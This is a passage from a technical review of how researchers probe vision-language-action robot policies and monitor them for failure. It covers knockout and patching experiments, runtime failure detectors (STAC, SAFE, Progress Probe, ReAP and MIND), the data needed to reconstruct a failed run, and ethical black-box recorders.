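| π0.5 | Images to actions | 4.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| OpenVLA | None | 74.5% | 75.5% | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| OpenVLA | Images with text | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
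| OpenVLA | Text to actions | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| OpenVLA | Images to actions | 16.0% | 44.0% | 32.5% | 1.0% |

In π0.5, the instruction probably affects the image positions first, and the action expert then gets the goal from them. On LIBERO-Goal, where only the instruction identifies the task, blocking the text from the action positions did no harm, but blocking the exchange between images and text cut success to 11.5%, which is close to chance. These results suggest a different reading from that of Shi and colleagues, who conclude that π0.5 acts mainly on visual information and that language has a limited role. An early transfer to the image positions would also explain why Grant and colleagues could add a goal at layers 2 and 5 of the backbone but not at layers 9 and 13, since the information may already have moved by then.

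OpenVLA can't use this route. It processes the image before the prompt, and each position can draw only on earlier ones, so the instruction can't affect the image positions. Its action tokens have to get the goal from the prompt. But the prompt also includes a fixed question around the instruction, and the zeros don't show which words in the prompt the policy needs.

Blocking all text from π0.5's action positions lowered success by almost 14 points on average over the four suites, mostly because of a large drop on LIBERO-Long. Blocking only the instruction's words lowered it by 1.3 points. Most of the damage therefore seems to come from losing the special tokens that mark the start and end of the text, rather than the instruction itself.

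The team also blocked connections in selected layers on LIBERO-Long. Blocking π0.5's visual route at its most vulnerable layers reduced its success rate to 4%, while OpenVLA's vulnerable layers spanned a wider range. Such a knockout tests whether a connection is necessary under that particular change, but not whether it is sufficient to produce the behaviour.

### Restoring an instruction one layer at a time

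The knockouts suggest that the goal reaches π0.5's action expert through the backbone. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, Wulff and Cangelosi (October 2026) looked for where the goal has an effect once it reaches the action expert. They studied π0.5 and GR00T N1.7, a later model than the one Grant and colleagues used.

Their main test is activation patching. They run the policy with the correct instruction and save its activations, then run it with an altered instruction and restore one layer's saved activation:

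$$\text{effect}(\ell) = M\big(a_\ell \leftarrow a_\ell^{\text{correct}}\big) - M\big(a_\ell^{\text{altered}}\big)$$

$M$ is the flow-matching error measured against the demonstrated action. A large effect means information changed by the new wording passes through layer $\ell$ and influences the predicted movement.

Testing every layer this way takes many runs, so they first estimated the effects with attribution patching:

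$$\text{estimate}(\ell) = \big(a_\ell^{\text{correct}} - a_\ell^{\text{altered}}\big) \cdot \nabla_{a_\ell} M$$

The gradient $\nabla_{a_\ell} M$ gives how fast the error changes with each coordinate of the activation. One backward pass computes it for every layer, but the estimate assumes that this rate stays constant all the way to the restored activation.

They took 10,000 moments from LIBERO-Long demonstrations and changed the instruction by using a synonym or a broader term, reversing a direction, naming an object not in the scene, or removing the text. Reversing a direction, such as replacing "right" with "left", had the largest estimated effects in the early layers of both models. Naming an absent object had about as little effect on GR00T N1.7 as using a synonym. Only some of the instructions contain a direction, so the comparison between reversed directions and other changes also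 involves different tasks.

In GR00T N1.7, most of the effect was in roughly the first ten of 32 layers, and it rose and fell in a regular pattern. This roughly matches the model's design, which lets the action generator attend to language only in every fourth layer. In π0.5, the effects were strongest in the first layers, around layer 6, and near the end.

The results for π0.5 are less certain. Estimated and measured effects had a correlation of 0.95 for GR00T N1.7 but only 0.09 for π0.5. For directions in π0.5, they had opposite signs. Wulff and Cangelosi also report that π0.5 responds more to verbs and GR00T N1.7 more to nouns, but the π0.5 result depends on the same unreliable estimates. The measured effects do support the importance of π0.5's early layers.

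All these measurements use recorded images and compare the action with the original demonstration. They can show that "left" affects the predicted movement, but not that the arm would go left. Showing that would require complete rollouts in which each altered instruction has a different correct action.

### Where the policy selects a goal and generates a motion

Grant and colleagues propose a division of labour in which the vision-language model selects the goal and the action expert turns it into movement. The other experiments support parts of this:

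| Experiment | Goal selection | Motor generation |
|---|---|---|
| Goals added by Grant and colleagues | Backbone in four policies, and its early layers in π0.5 | Not tested directly |
| Recordings injected by Grant and colleagues | Weak redirection through SmolVLA's vision-language model | Action expert in π0.5 and SmolVLA |
| Knockouts by Shi and colleagues | Exchange between images and text in π0.5, and access to the prompt in OpenVLA | Mainly the route from images to actions in π0.5 |
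| Patching by Wulff and Cangelosi | Language still has effects inside both action experts | Not tested separately |
| Steering by Häon and colleagues | Not tested | Mainly later layers in OpenVLA |

The results are easiest to reconcile if the backbone combines the instruction with the images and the action expert uses the result to compute the motion. The expert needs information about the goal to choose between the soup and the milk. Grant and colleagues' probes could identify the goal from π0.5's expert with 63% to 66% accuracy, compared with a peak of 76% in the backbone, and that gap is too small to support a clean separation between goals in the backbone and motion in the expert.

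Injecting a whole recording into SmolVLA's vision-language model usually made the robot stall and rarely sent it to the other task. This result may not conflict with the successful goal edits, because the recording also replaced information about the scene. The expert may have received a goal and object positions that didn't match what the robot's joints were doing.

In OpenVLA and OpenVLA-OFT, one network handles both language and motion, so no separate expert contains the motor program. Häon and colleagues found vectors that favour action tokens in every layer of OpenVLA, with the most in the last layer. OpenVLA-OFT barely responded when Grant and colleagues tried to add a goal. It must represent the goal in some form, since it completed all 30 trials with the true instruction, but their edit didn't reach or reproduce that representation.

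Grant and colleagues suggest a rule for diagnosing policies with separate pathways. A robot that moves confidently to the wrong place probably has a fault in its action expert, while one that never commits to a movement probably has a fault in its vision-language model. The rule comes from failures they caused by injection. A robot that fetches ketchup instead of soup because its vision-language model confused the two would also move confidently to the wrong place, so the rule can suggest where to look but can't establish which part is at fault.

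### Unnatural states and hidden causes

Grant and colleagues measured how far π0.5's injected activations lay from a sample of normal ones. At layer 16, only 0.4% fell within the range that covered 95% of the normal activations. The random controls were at least as unusual and didn't produce task A, so being unusual can't by itself explain the override, though it could still explain why a policy fails.

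Shi and colleagues found that blocking the exchange between images and text reduced π0.5's success on LIBERO-Long from 93.5% to zero. When they also blocked the action positions' access to the text, success rose to 71.5%. The exchange therefore isn't strictly necessary for those tasks, though an auditor who blocked only the exchange would have concluded that it was. Text that the network had processed without images probably caused the action expert to produce the wrong actions.

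Redundancy causes the opposite error. If two features can each make the arm close the gripper, removing only one changes nothing, so both look irrelevant. Grant and colleagues removed single features from five policies and found no effect on success in 28% of cases for SmolVLA and 92% for OpenVLA-OFT, with the other three policies in between. Finding no effect is more convincing if the auditor also removes groups of related features, including enough of them to make the robot fail.

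These experiments cover only a few policies, mostly fine-tuned on the same simulated tasks, and the results differ by architecture. Häon and colleagues found that the effect of a vector labelled "up" could change between models and tasks, so an auditor has to repeat the intervention on the checkpoint running the robot.

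## Detecting failures while the robot runs

Intervention experiments need many runs from the same starting state, but a robot at work gets only one attempt at a task. A runtime monitor is a program that scores a rollout in progress and raises an alarm when failure looks likely, so that the robot can stop or ask for help. Monitors use the same evidence as audits, such as video, action chunks and activations. An auditor can later use the alarm to find the moment worth examining.

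### Scores, thresholds and false alarms

Let $\tau_t$ be everything recorded up to time $t$. The monitor computes a score $s(\tau_t)$, which should be higher when failure is more likely, and compares it with a threshold $\delta$. The detection time is the first moment when the score passes the threshold:

$$T_\delta = \min\{t : s(\tau_t) > \delta\}$$

If the score never passes it, $T_\delta$ is infinite. With a time limit $H$ for the task, two rates describe how well the monitor works:

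$$\text{catch rate} = P(T_\delta \le H \mid \text{failure}), \qquad \text{false-alarm rate} = P(T_\delta \le H \mid \text{success})$$

Lowering the threshold raises alarms earlier and catches more failures, but it also flags more successful runs. Early alarms are hard to get right because they are based on less data. For example, a robot that will drop the soup after eight seconds may look normal after two.

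A successful run counts as a false alarm if the monitor flags it at any moment. If each check had an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, 20 checks would flag about 64% of successful runs (1 − 0.95²⁰). Engineers therefore set the alarm threshold to limit false alarms over the whole rollout, often by conformal calibration on successful runs. This bounds the false-alarm rate if new runs resemble the calibration runs, but it doesn't guarantee that the monitor will catch any given share of failures.

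To compare monitors without choosing a threshold, researchers again report AUROC, here the chance that a failed rollout has a higher peak score than a successful one. A monitor can get a high AUROC in a trivial way. Suppose a robot attempts a hard task 100 times and fails 80 times, then attempts an easy task 100 times and fails 10 times. A monitor that only recognises the task, and gives every hard run the same high score, gets

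$$\frac{80 \times 90 + \tfrac12(80 \times 20 + 10 \times 90)}{90 \times 110} = 0.85,$$

counting ties as half. It can't tell which attempts at the hard task will fail.

AUROC also doesn't reflect how rare failures are. Suppose 5% of 1,000 runs fail, and a monitor catches 90% of failures and falsely flags 5% of successes. It raises 45 true alarms (90% of 50) and about 48 false ones (5% of 950), so slightly more than half of its alarms are false. Researchers often test monitors on sets where half the runs fail. On such a set of 1,000 runs, the same monitor would raise 450 true alarms and 25 false ones.

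Whether 48 false alarms are too many depends on what an alarm triggers. A one-second pause is much less disruptive than calling someone over from another room. Raising the alarm threshold to cut the false-alarm rate to 1% would leave about ten false alarms, but it would probably also miss some of the 45 real failures.

### Disagreement between successive action chunks

Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies*, built a monitor called Sentinel from two detectors. The faster one, STAC, checks whether the policy keeps changing its plan:

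1. If the policy plans again after the robot has executed ten commands of a 50-command chunk, the 40 left over cover the same moments as 40 in the new chunk.
2. At each planning step, STAC samples a batch of chunks from the policy.
3. It measures the statistical distance between the old and new batches over the shared moments.
4. It adds up these distances and raises an alarm when the total passes the threshold.

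The score after $j$ replanning steps is

$$\eta = \sum_{i=0}^{j-1} D(P_i, Q_{i+1}),$$

where $P_i$ is the old batch's distribution over the shared moments, $Q_{i+1}$ is the new batch's, and $D$ is the distance between them.

STAC compares batches of chunks because two single chunks can differ by chance. If half the chunks pass the milk carton on the left and half on the right at both steps, the batches match, even though one chunk from each might differ. If all the chunks go left at one step and right at the next, the batches differ, and the arm may hit the carton.

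STAC needs no data from failed runs. Agia and colleagues set its threshold at the 95th percentile of the totals from successful runs, using 50 runs per simulated task and ten on a real robot. Ten runs are very few, since even a threshold at the highest of their totals guarantees only a false-alarm rate of at most 1 in 11, or about 9%.

Sentinel was tested on diffusion policies, each trained for one task, not on VLAs. On a simulated task where two mobile robots close a box, STAC caught 99% of failures and raised no alarm in 94% of successes. It caught only 44% of failures on tests where the policies mostly failed without erratic motion, such as by stalling or drifting off course. Because STAC looks for inconsistent plans, it would probably also miss a robot that moves smoothly to the ketchup every time.

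STAC has done much worse on some VLAs. In *SAFE*, Gu, Ju and colleagues (2025) measured an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.85 on π0-FAST but 0.47 to 0.48 on π0, which is no better than chance. They sampled ten chunks per step, compared with 256 in the original, which may explain part of the difference. STAC can't be used on OpenVLA, which outputs one action at a time and so has no overlapping plans to compare.

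Sampling also takes time. In *ReAP*, Liu, Qing and colleagues (2026) measured 224 milliseconds for one STAC check on π0.5. That includes the policy's own inference, which takes 67 milliseconds by itself.

### A vision-language model watching the video

Sentinel's slower detector is a general-purpose VLM, such as GPT-4o, that checks whether the robot is making progress. The VLM receives a description of the task, the camera images so far, the elapsed time and the time limit. It writes out its reasoning and answers "ok" or "failure". It needs no training on the robot's rollouts.

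The model needs the sequence of images to tell failures from successes. Given a single frame from the box task, GPT-4o flagged every rollout as a failure, including the successes. With video, it detected 77% of failures and correctly raised no alarm in 91% of successes. It took 14 seconds on average to answer, which is acceptable when a robot has stalled but too slow when a can is about to fall.

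The two detectors catch different failures. On the tests where STAC alone caught 44% of failures, the combination caught 93%, while the false-alarm rate rose by 7%. In 20 trials of a real robot pushing a chair, ten of which failed, STAC caught eight failures and GPT-4o caught nine. Together they caught all ten, with one false alarm. Combining the detectors this way makes false alarms more likely, because either one can flag a successful run.

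Newer video monitors use models trained on robot data. Robometer, a VLM with 4 billion parameters, learned to estimate task progress from videos of successful and failed attempts. In *Progress Probes P²*, Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026) tested it on π0.5 in simulation. Its AUROC was 0.779 as released and 0.922 after they fine-tuned it on successes and failures from their own tasks. One check took 550 milliseconds, far less than GPT-4o's 14 seconds but still several times longer than one π0.5 inference.

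### Classifiers on the policy's activations

A VLA has already computed its activations by the time it acts, so a monitor that uses them adds almost no delay. Gu and colleagues' monitor, SAFE, takes activations from the last layer and combines them into one vector $e_t$. A small network $g$ turns each vector into a number, and the score is a running sum:

$$s_t = \sum_{i=1}^{t} \sigma(g(e_i))$$

The function $\sigma$ keeps each term between 0 and 1. Training raises the score at every step of a failed rollout and lowers it at every step of a successful one. A second version replaces the sum with an LSTM, a small network that carries information from one step to the next.

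The team trained SAFE on several tasks at once and tested it on others. In simulation they used OpenVLA, π0 and π0-FAST on LIBERO-Long, holding out three of the ten tasks, and a reproduction of π0 on another benchmark. They also ran π0-FAST on a real arm, with 30 successes and 30 failures for each of 13 tasks.

On held-out simulated tasks, the running-sum version of SAFE had an average AUROC of 0.78, compared with 0.74 for the best simpler method, which compares each new activation with stored ones from successes and failures. On familiar tasks, the two were about equal. SAFE added less than a millisecond per inference.

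The comparison also included scores based on action-token probabilities, which the policy already produces. On OpenVLA, these scores had an AUROC of 0.44 to 0.54, so they were almost no help in predicting whether a rollout would fail. A near tie between two bins may still be useful to an auditor looking at a single decision.

SAFE is convenient to train because it needs only a label for how each rollout ended. But if the robot works normally for ten seconds and then drops the soup, training treats those ten seconds as part of a failure. The classifier can therefore learn to recognise starting conditions that tend to precede failure, such as an awkward layout or a difficult task.

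Bhardwaj and colleagues removed the need for failed rollouts. Their Progress Probe is a linear probe on π0.5's vision-language backbone that predicts how much of the task remains. In a successful run of length $T$, the label at time $t$ is $1 - t/T$. The monitor compares the probe's estimate $\hat\zeta_t$ with what the clock would suggest:

$$s_t = \hat\zeta_t - \left(1 - \frac{t}{\mu}\right)$$

Here $\mu$ is the average length of a successful run. Suppose $\mu$ is 200 steps and the threshold is 0.3. At step 120, 40% of the task should remain. If the soup is still on the table and the probe gives 75% remaining, the score is 0.35 and the alarm goes off.

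The formula makes this monitor partly a timer. If the probe's estimate stays between 0 and 1, the alarm in this example can't go off before step 60 and must go off soon after step 260, even if the probe has learned nothing. When failed runs continue to the time limit, a plain timer could distinguish many of them from successful runs. Bhardwaj and colleagues compared their method with many other monitors, but not with a timer.

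The probe was trained on 300 successful rollouts from six simulated tasks and tested on 600 more, half of them failures. Its AUROC was 0.909, compared with 0.930 for SAFE's running-sum version, which also used 300 failed rollouts. On tasks they weren't trained on, the probe scored 0.900 and SAFE scored 0.896. SAFE was better at separating normal moments from those after a failure, with an AUROC of 0.894 against the probe's 0.788. STAC's AUROC on whole rollouts was 0.477. The probe itself took 0.026 milliseconds to run.

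These AUROCs look excellent, but the catch rates are less so. With thresholds that flag 5% of successes, this is the share of failures each monitor had caught by a given point in the episode:

| Monitor | 25% | 50% | 75% | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress Probe | 0% | 19% | 54% | 64% |
| SAFE, running sum | 0% | 8% | 41% | 77% |
| SAFE, LSTM | 11% | 37% | 59% | 72% |
| Robometer, fine-tuned | 0% | 34% | 62% | 72% |

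None reached the 90% assumed in the earlier example of 1,000 runs. With the Progress Probe's 64%, that example would give 32 true alarms and there would still be about 48 false ones.

On a real arm, the probe's results varied widely between tasks. Its AUROC for individual moments was 0.92 for moving an open bag of candy but 0.26 for pouring coffee beans. Bhardwaj and colleagues report an average of 0.78 over the six tasks, although the six listed values average 0.72. They suggest that spilled beans occupy too little of the image to change the activations much. However, a probe trained without the coffee-bean task scored 0.84 on it, which is hard to explain if the activations contain no signal. Each task had only 20 test rollouts, so neither coffee-bean score is very reliable.

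High scores from these probes don't establish that a policy recognises its own failures. Bhardwaj and colleagues trained the same kind of probe on PaliGemma, the vision-language model from which π0.5 was built. That probe had an AUROC of 0.88, compared with 0.93 for π0.5 in the same comparison. Training on robot actions seems to help, but the probe achieved most of the performance using a clock and a model that had never been trained on robots.

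### Predicting the consequences of an action

Sometimes nothing looks wrong until the robot executes the next chunk. Liu and colleagues designed ReAP to check the chunk first:

1. A detector turns the current camera images into a short vector, and the vector into a risk between 0 and 1.
2. A predictor takes this vector and the proposed actions, and estimates what the vector will be after the robot executes them.
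3. The detector's final stage turns the predicted vector into a second risk.
4. The monitor raises an alarm if either risk passes its own threshold.

If the gripper is above the soup and the action chunk would close the fingers too high, the current image may look fine, but the predicted vector should resemble those from earlier runs just after a missed grasp.

The team trained both parts on successful and failed rollouts of the monitored policy. The target risk stays at 0 throughout a success and rises steadily from 0 to 1 during a failure, so nobody has to mark when a rollout went wrong. ReAP doesn't use the policy's activations, so a customer of a hosted model could in principle use it with only the images and the returned actions, given enough failed rollouts for training.

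Liu and colleagues score monitors by balanced time-weighted accuracy, which rewards early alarms:

$$\text{bTWA} = \frac12\left(\frac{1}{N_{\text{fail}}}\sum_{i \in \text{caught}}\Big(1 - \frac{t_i}{T_i}\Big) + \frac{N_{\text{quiet}}}{N_{\text{success}}}\right)$$

Here $t_i$ is the alarm time in a caught failure of length $T_i$, and $N_{\text{quiet}}$ is the number of successes without an alarm. A monitor scores 0.5 if it never raises an alarm or always raises one immediately. It scores 0.75 if it catches every failure halfway through with no false alarms.

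| Policy and tasks | ReAP | ReAP's detector alone | Better version of SAFE |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, LIBERO-Long | 0.701 | 0.671 | 0.622 |
| π0, LIBERO-Long | 0.780 | 0.750 | 0.758 |
| π0.5, eight two-armed tasks | 0.701 | 0.689 | 0.589 |
| Fast-WAM (a world action model), eight two-armed tasks | 0.651 | 0.626 | 0.578 |

ReAP had the highest score in all four settings, mainly because it combined reasonable accuracy with earlier alarms. On balanced accuracy, which ignores timing, another monitor scored higher in three of the four.

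The predictor uses the proposed action. On OpenVLA, replacing each action chunk with one from another rollout of the same task lowered the predictor's score from 0.683 to 0.618, and retraining it with all actions set to zero lowered the score to 0.520. But adding the predictor to the detector raised bTWA by only 0.012 to 0.030, so most of ReAP's performance comes from recognising trouble in the current image.

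On a real robot running π0.5, ReAP had the best score for stacking plates and picking up cubes, while SAFE did better at folding cloth. The alarms did not stop the robot in these trials, so the results don't show whether the warnings came early enough to prevent failures. The detector takes about 10 milliseconds, and the predictor adds 14 milliseconds to each policy inference.

Compared with the earlier monitors, Progress Probes reduced the data an engineer has to collect, and ReAP added information about actions the robot hasn't taken yet. The costs below come from different computers, so only large differences matter:

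| Monitor | Input | Rollouts needed | Policies tested | Added time per check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STAC | Batches of action chunks | Successes, for the threshold | Diffusion policies; later π0, π0-FAST and π0.5 | About 157 ms on π0.5 |
| Sentinel's VLM | Task description and video | None | Diffusion policies | About 14 s with GPT-4o |
| SAFE | Last-layer activations | Successes and failures | OpenVLA, π0, π0-FAST; later π0.5 | Under 1 ms |
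| Progress Probe | Backbone activations and elapsed time | Successes only | π0.5 | 0.026 ms |
| ReAP | Images and proposed actions | Successes and failures | OpenVLA, π0, π0.5, Fast-WAM | 10 ms for the detector, 14 ms for the predictor |

### Splitting an alarm into named features

All these monitors reduce a rollout to one or two numbers. When SAFE's score rises, the auditor learns that the activations resemble those from failed runs, but not how. Ahmed and colleagues designed MIND's alarm score to split into named parts.

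MIND starts from the named sparse-autoencoder features described earlier. At every step it records five numbers for each feature: whether it is active now, how often it was active over the last 4, 16 and 64 frames, and how often it recently switched on or off. The score is a weighted sum of all these numbers, $s_t = w \cdot z_t + w_0$.

The team fitted the weights to tell frames from successful runs apart from frames after a failure had begun. They counted a failure as starting when the robot last dropped the object, or when 90% of successful runs had reached a stage that the failed run never reached, whichever came first. They left out the earlier frames of failed runs, which avoids SAFE's problem of labelling normal behaviour as failure. The alarm goes off only after the score has stayed above the threshold for three frames in a row.

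Because the score is a weighted sum, its difference from the average score in successful runs, $\bar s$, splits exactly:

$$s_t - \bar s = \sum_j w_j\,(z_{t,j} - \bar z_j)$$

Each term is one feature's weight multiplied by how far that feature is from its usual value, $\bar z_j$. Adding the terms for all features with the same name gives that name's contribution to the alarm.

Ahmed and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that closes its gripper before reaching a bowl. The table works through such a case with invented numbers, using only the share of recent frames in which each feature was active:

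| Named feature | Weight | Usual share | Share now | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gripper closing next | 2.0 | 0.10 | 0.60 | +1.00 |
| Bowl grasped | −2.0 | 0.40 | 0.00 | +0.80 |
| Gripper near bowl | −1.0 | 0.50 | 0.00 | +0.50 |
| Arm moving down next | 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.50 | +0.10 |

The contributions add up to 2.40. If the average score in successful runs is −2, the score is now 0.40, which would trigger an alarm with a threshold of zero. Most of the rise comes from a feature that was active too early and another that never became active.

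An auditor can't tell from the video whether the policy misjudged the bowl's position or started closing the gripper too soon. MIND's record seems to support the second explanation. If the policy had judged the bowl to be closer than it was, we might expect the "gripper near bowl" feature to be active, but it was inactive. However, an inactive feature is weak evidence. A better test would be to rerun the attempt from the same state, suppress the closing feature and see if the arm carries on to the bowl.

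The split accounts exactly for the alarm's score, but it doesn't show what caused the robot's action. The weights can also be somewhat arbitrary. If "bowl grasped" and "bowl lifted" usually occur together, fitting could give most of the weight to either one. Ahmed and colleagues checked this by refitting the alarm 20 times on resampled data. The name with the largest contribution stayed in the top three in a median of 90% to 95% of refits.

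Using named features doesn't seem to make detection worse. On π0.5 in simulation, MIND had an AUROC of 0.991, compared with 0.988 for a monitor that used the full activations, a difference within the margin of error. At the chosen thresholds, MIND caught 99% of failures and falsely flagged 3% of successes, while the other monitor caught 95% and falsely flagged 6%. MIND's median alarm came 10 steps after the failure began, compared with 25 for the other monitor.

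MIND detected failures sooner than a plain timer. Ahmed and colleagues tested a timer that raises an alarm when a run outlasts 95% of successful ones. It went off 49 to 158 steps after the failure began, while MIND took 10 to 28 steps.

On OpenVLA, a variant that takes the highest of three scores, one of them from a decision tree, did best on two of the three suites. The exact split applies only to the linear score, so choosing the most accurate version can mean losing part of the explanation.

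Results on a real arm were much weaker. MIND's AUROC was 0.70 for putting a pot and its lid on a stove and 0.60 for stacking cups, and the uncertainty range for both figures included 0.5, which is chance level. Operators had ended failing attempts about two seconds after they went wrong, so the recordings contained little of each failure.

### Symptoms, causes and new conditions

MIND can predict a failure accurately but misdiagnose its type. A small language model turned each alarm's record into a short note on what had gone wrong. On OpenVLA, where the alarm's AUROC was 0.89 to 1.00, the note named the right type of failure in only 15 of 48 cases. A fixed rule applied to the same record did about as well, so the language model wasn't the main problem. Ahmed and colleagues attribute the errors to the list of concepts, which didn't distinguish enough stages of the task.

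An accurate failure monitor may be detecting a symptom rather than a cause. If the model's activations change after a soup can slips, a monitor can detect the slip perfectly without any information about why the grip was poor. The same activations would probably change whether the gripper closed too early, the can was wet or someone knocked the arm.

Alarms that come before the failure are harder to interpret. Gu and colleagues see them as an advantage because SAFE can sometimes warn before a person would say that anything had gone wrong. Ahmed and colleagues are more suspicious, and suggest that such alarms respond to early differences between episodes. On two OpenVLA suites, 29% to 38% of the alarms based on full activations came before the failure began, compared with 7% to 21% for the variant of MIND that combines three scores.

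Both could be right, because a difficult layout is a real reason to expect failure. To test whether a policy's activations contain information beyond the layout's difficulty, an auditor could run the policy many times from the same starting state with the same instruction, varying only the starting noise. If scores taken before anything visibly goes wrong still separate the later failures from the successes, the signal must come from something that developed during the run. The auditor would still need an intervention to show that this development contributed to the failure.

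Thresholds can also stop working when conditions change. Agia and colleagues tested several monitors that raise an alarm when images look unlike those from successful runs. After they changed the size of the box in their simulation, the policy still succeeded in 41% of attempts, but these monitors flagged every success as a failure because the images were unfamiliar.

MIND had the opposite problem with the cups. Its best version caught every failure on the second cup but missed every failure on the first, because attempts that failed on the first cup ended before reaching any state the monitor had learned to recognise as a failure.

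Updating the policy raises the same difficulty, even in the same kitchen. Fine-tuning can change what a direction in the activations represents, so a probe fitted to the old version may give meaningless scores on the new one. ReAP doesn't use activations, but it learned from the old policy's failures, and the new policy may fail in other ways. An engineer can check the false-alarm rate after an update by running the robot on tasks it usually completes and counting how many successful runs the old threshold flags. Checking the catch rate takes longer, because the engineer has to wait for failures or cause them deliberately.

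## Recording a run so that it can be reconstructed

A monitor can mark when a run went wrong, but an investigator can examine that moment later only if the robot saved the right data. For a planner, a text log can supply much of that data. Agent2Act, for example, logs the proposal, command and outcome separately, so an investigator can often narrow a failure down to one step. A similar log for a VLA might contain "put the soup in the basket" followed by 40 seconds of joint angles, with no record of the choices in between.

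### What the record has to contain

If the arm knocks over the milk carton on its way to the soup, the investigator first wants to recompute the inference behind that motion by giving the same network the same inputs and getting the same action chunk. She can then change one input at a time.

| Item to save | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|
| Camera images after cropping and resizing | The network may receive different pixels in the rerun |
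| Instruction as the network received it, and any subtask it wrote | The rerun may start from different words |
| Joint state | The network computes a motion for a different pose |
| Weights, scaling constants and software version | Another version may choose another motion |
| Sampling noise | A flow-matching policy produces a different chunk |
| Full action chunk | There is nothing to check the rerun against |
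| Which commands the robot executed | Nobody can tell where one chunk gave way to the next |
| Changes made by safety software | The policy may get the blame for another program's motion |
| Times of image capture and of each command | The investigator may match a chunk to the wrong images |

Noise is the easiest item to overlook. A rerun with fresh noise may pass the carton safely, and the investigator could then wrongly clear the policy. If the noise wasn't saved, she can still run the same inference 1,000 times with fresh noise. If 30 of the chunks hit the carton, the policy had about a 3% chance of proposing a collision at that moment. That figure may be more useful than one exact replay for deciding whether to withdraw the robot from use. Saving only the random seed takes less space, but it works only if the later software generates the same numbers from the seed.

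When safety software changes a policy's commands, a log of only the original commands or only the executed ones can mislead an investigator. Say the policy's chunk lifts the gripper 6 cm to clear the carton, and a speed limiter cuts the lift to 2 cm. With only the executed commands, it looks as if the policy aimed too low, and with only the chunk, it looks as if the motors failed.

Timing matters because the arm may keep moving while the network computes. At 50 commands a second, the arm can execute three more commands during π0.5's 67-millisecond inference. If a log timestamps images when it writes them to disk instead of when the camera took them, it could easily pair an action chunk with an image the network never received.

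Some developers already record part of what is needed to reconstruct a run. *Recova* (2026) describes a robot that recovers from its own failures with help from an AI agent. Its session log records which controller was acting, where each episode began and ended, the outcome, and the monitor's images, prompts, responses and timestamps. It also includes the failed attempts that the developers leave out of the training data. An investigator could use the log to tell whether the policy or another controller was moving the arm, but the listed items don't include the sampling noise.

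Even with a complete record, an investigator can only rerun the network on the saved images. If a changed instruction sends the arm somewhere new, those images no longer match what the cameras would see. *F4R* (2026) offers a partial solution. It rebuilds the scene of a failure in simulation from the instruction and two camera streams, so that the policy can practise there. An investigator could use such a reconstruction to test altered rollouts from start to finish, although it is hard to tell from video how heavy or slippery the can was.

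### Saving activations or recomputing them

The robot could also save its activations as it runs. The data rate is a product of six numbers:

$$\text{bytes per second} = \text{layers} \times \text{positions} \times \text{width} \times \text{bytes per number} \times \text{steps} \times \text{inferences per second}$$

Physical Intelligence has published π0.5's dimensions with its code. The backbone has room for three images of 256 tokens each and 200 text tokens, which makes 968 positions, and it runs once per inference. The action expert runs once for each of ten flow-matching steps, also called denoising steps. At two bytes per number, saving one vector per layer and position takes this much:

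| Part | Layers | Positions | Width | Steps | Per inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backbone | 18 | 968 | 2,048 | 1 | 71.4 MB |
| Action expert | 18 | 50 | 1,024 | 10 | 18.4 MB |

A robot that executes 50 commands a second, ten from each chunk, runs inference five times a second. At that rate, the recording grows by about 449 MB a second, or 1.6 TB an hour.

The inputs are far smaller than the activations. Three uncompressed colour images of 224 by 224 pixels take 452 kB. The noise and the finished chunk take 6.4 kB each, since the code pads every command to 32 numbers of four bytes. The instruction and joint state add very little, so the total is about 8.4 GB an hour, roughly 190 times less. Recomputing the activations also lets an investigator examine any layer, not just those saved during the run.

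Recomputation fails if the weights are gone. Only the provider can rerun a hosted model, and it may have retired that version. Lossy compression of the recorded images is another risk, because the network then receives slightly different pixels in the rerun. If a policy carries information over from earlier inferences, recomputing its output requires the whole input history, not just the last set of inputs.

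Different hardware can also change the result. Computers round after each addition, so the same numbers added in a different order can give a slightly different sum, and the order may depend on the chip and the software library. The difference is usually negligible, but in a policy with action tokens it can change which bin the policy chooses when two are nearly tied.

If the recomputed chunk matches the saved one, the recomputed activations are probably right too. One possible reason for a mismatch is that somebody altered the activations during the run, as in activation injection. Recomputation would not reproduce that change, because it shows only what the network would have done undisturbed.

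A compromise is to hold the last 30 seconds of activations in memory, about 13.5 GB, and write them to disk only when a monitor raises an alarm. This would lose the activations from failures that the monitor misses or catches too late.

### The ethical black box

Winfield and Jirotka (2017), in *The case for an ethical black box*, proposed that robots carry the equivalent of a flight data recorder to continuously save sensor readings and relevant internal data. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) applied the idea to robots with an "ethical governor", a component that checks planned actions against ethical rules. It argues that a record of the governor's internal states would let an investigator see exactly why the robot made a wrong decision. That is plausible for a program that applies explicit rules, but not for a VLA.

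*Robot Accident Investigation* (Winfield, Winkle and colleagues, 2020) works through a fictional case in which an elderly woman falls in her kitchen and her care robot doesn't call for help. The black box contains no record of the fall, but it shows that the robot kept losing its connection to the hub that relayed data from the home's sensors. The investigators test each suspected cause by asking whether the accident would have happened without it. They conclude that the robot didn't cause the fall, and that the lost connection was a major reason it raised no alarm. A recorder works well here because the fault was in the communication between parts of the system, and nobody had to explain a learned network's choice.

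*An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) turned the proposal into a draft open standard with a record format. Apart from times and bookkeeping, every field in the robot's operational records is optional, including camera frames, motor commands and decisions. A decision is a four-digit code with an optional reason, such as "obstacle detected" for a left turn. The suggested defaults save motor data every two seconds and a camera frame every ten.

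Those intervals may suit a slow robot with a short list of behaviours, but at five inferences a second, π0.5 would produce 50 chunks between saved frames. The format also stores frames as JPEGs, which are lossy. Manufacturers can define extra fields, so the format could hold a full VLA record, but the draft does not require one.

### IEEE 7001

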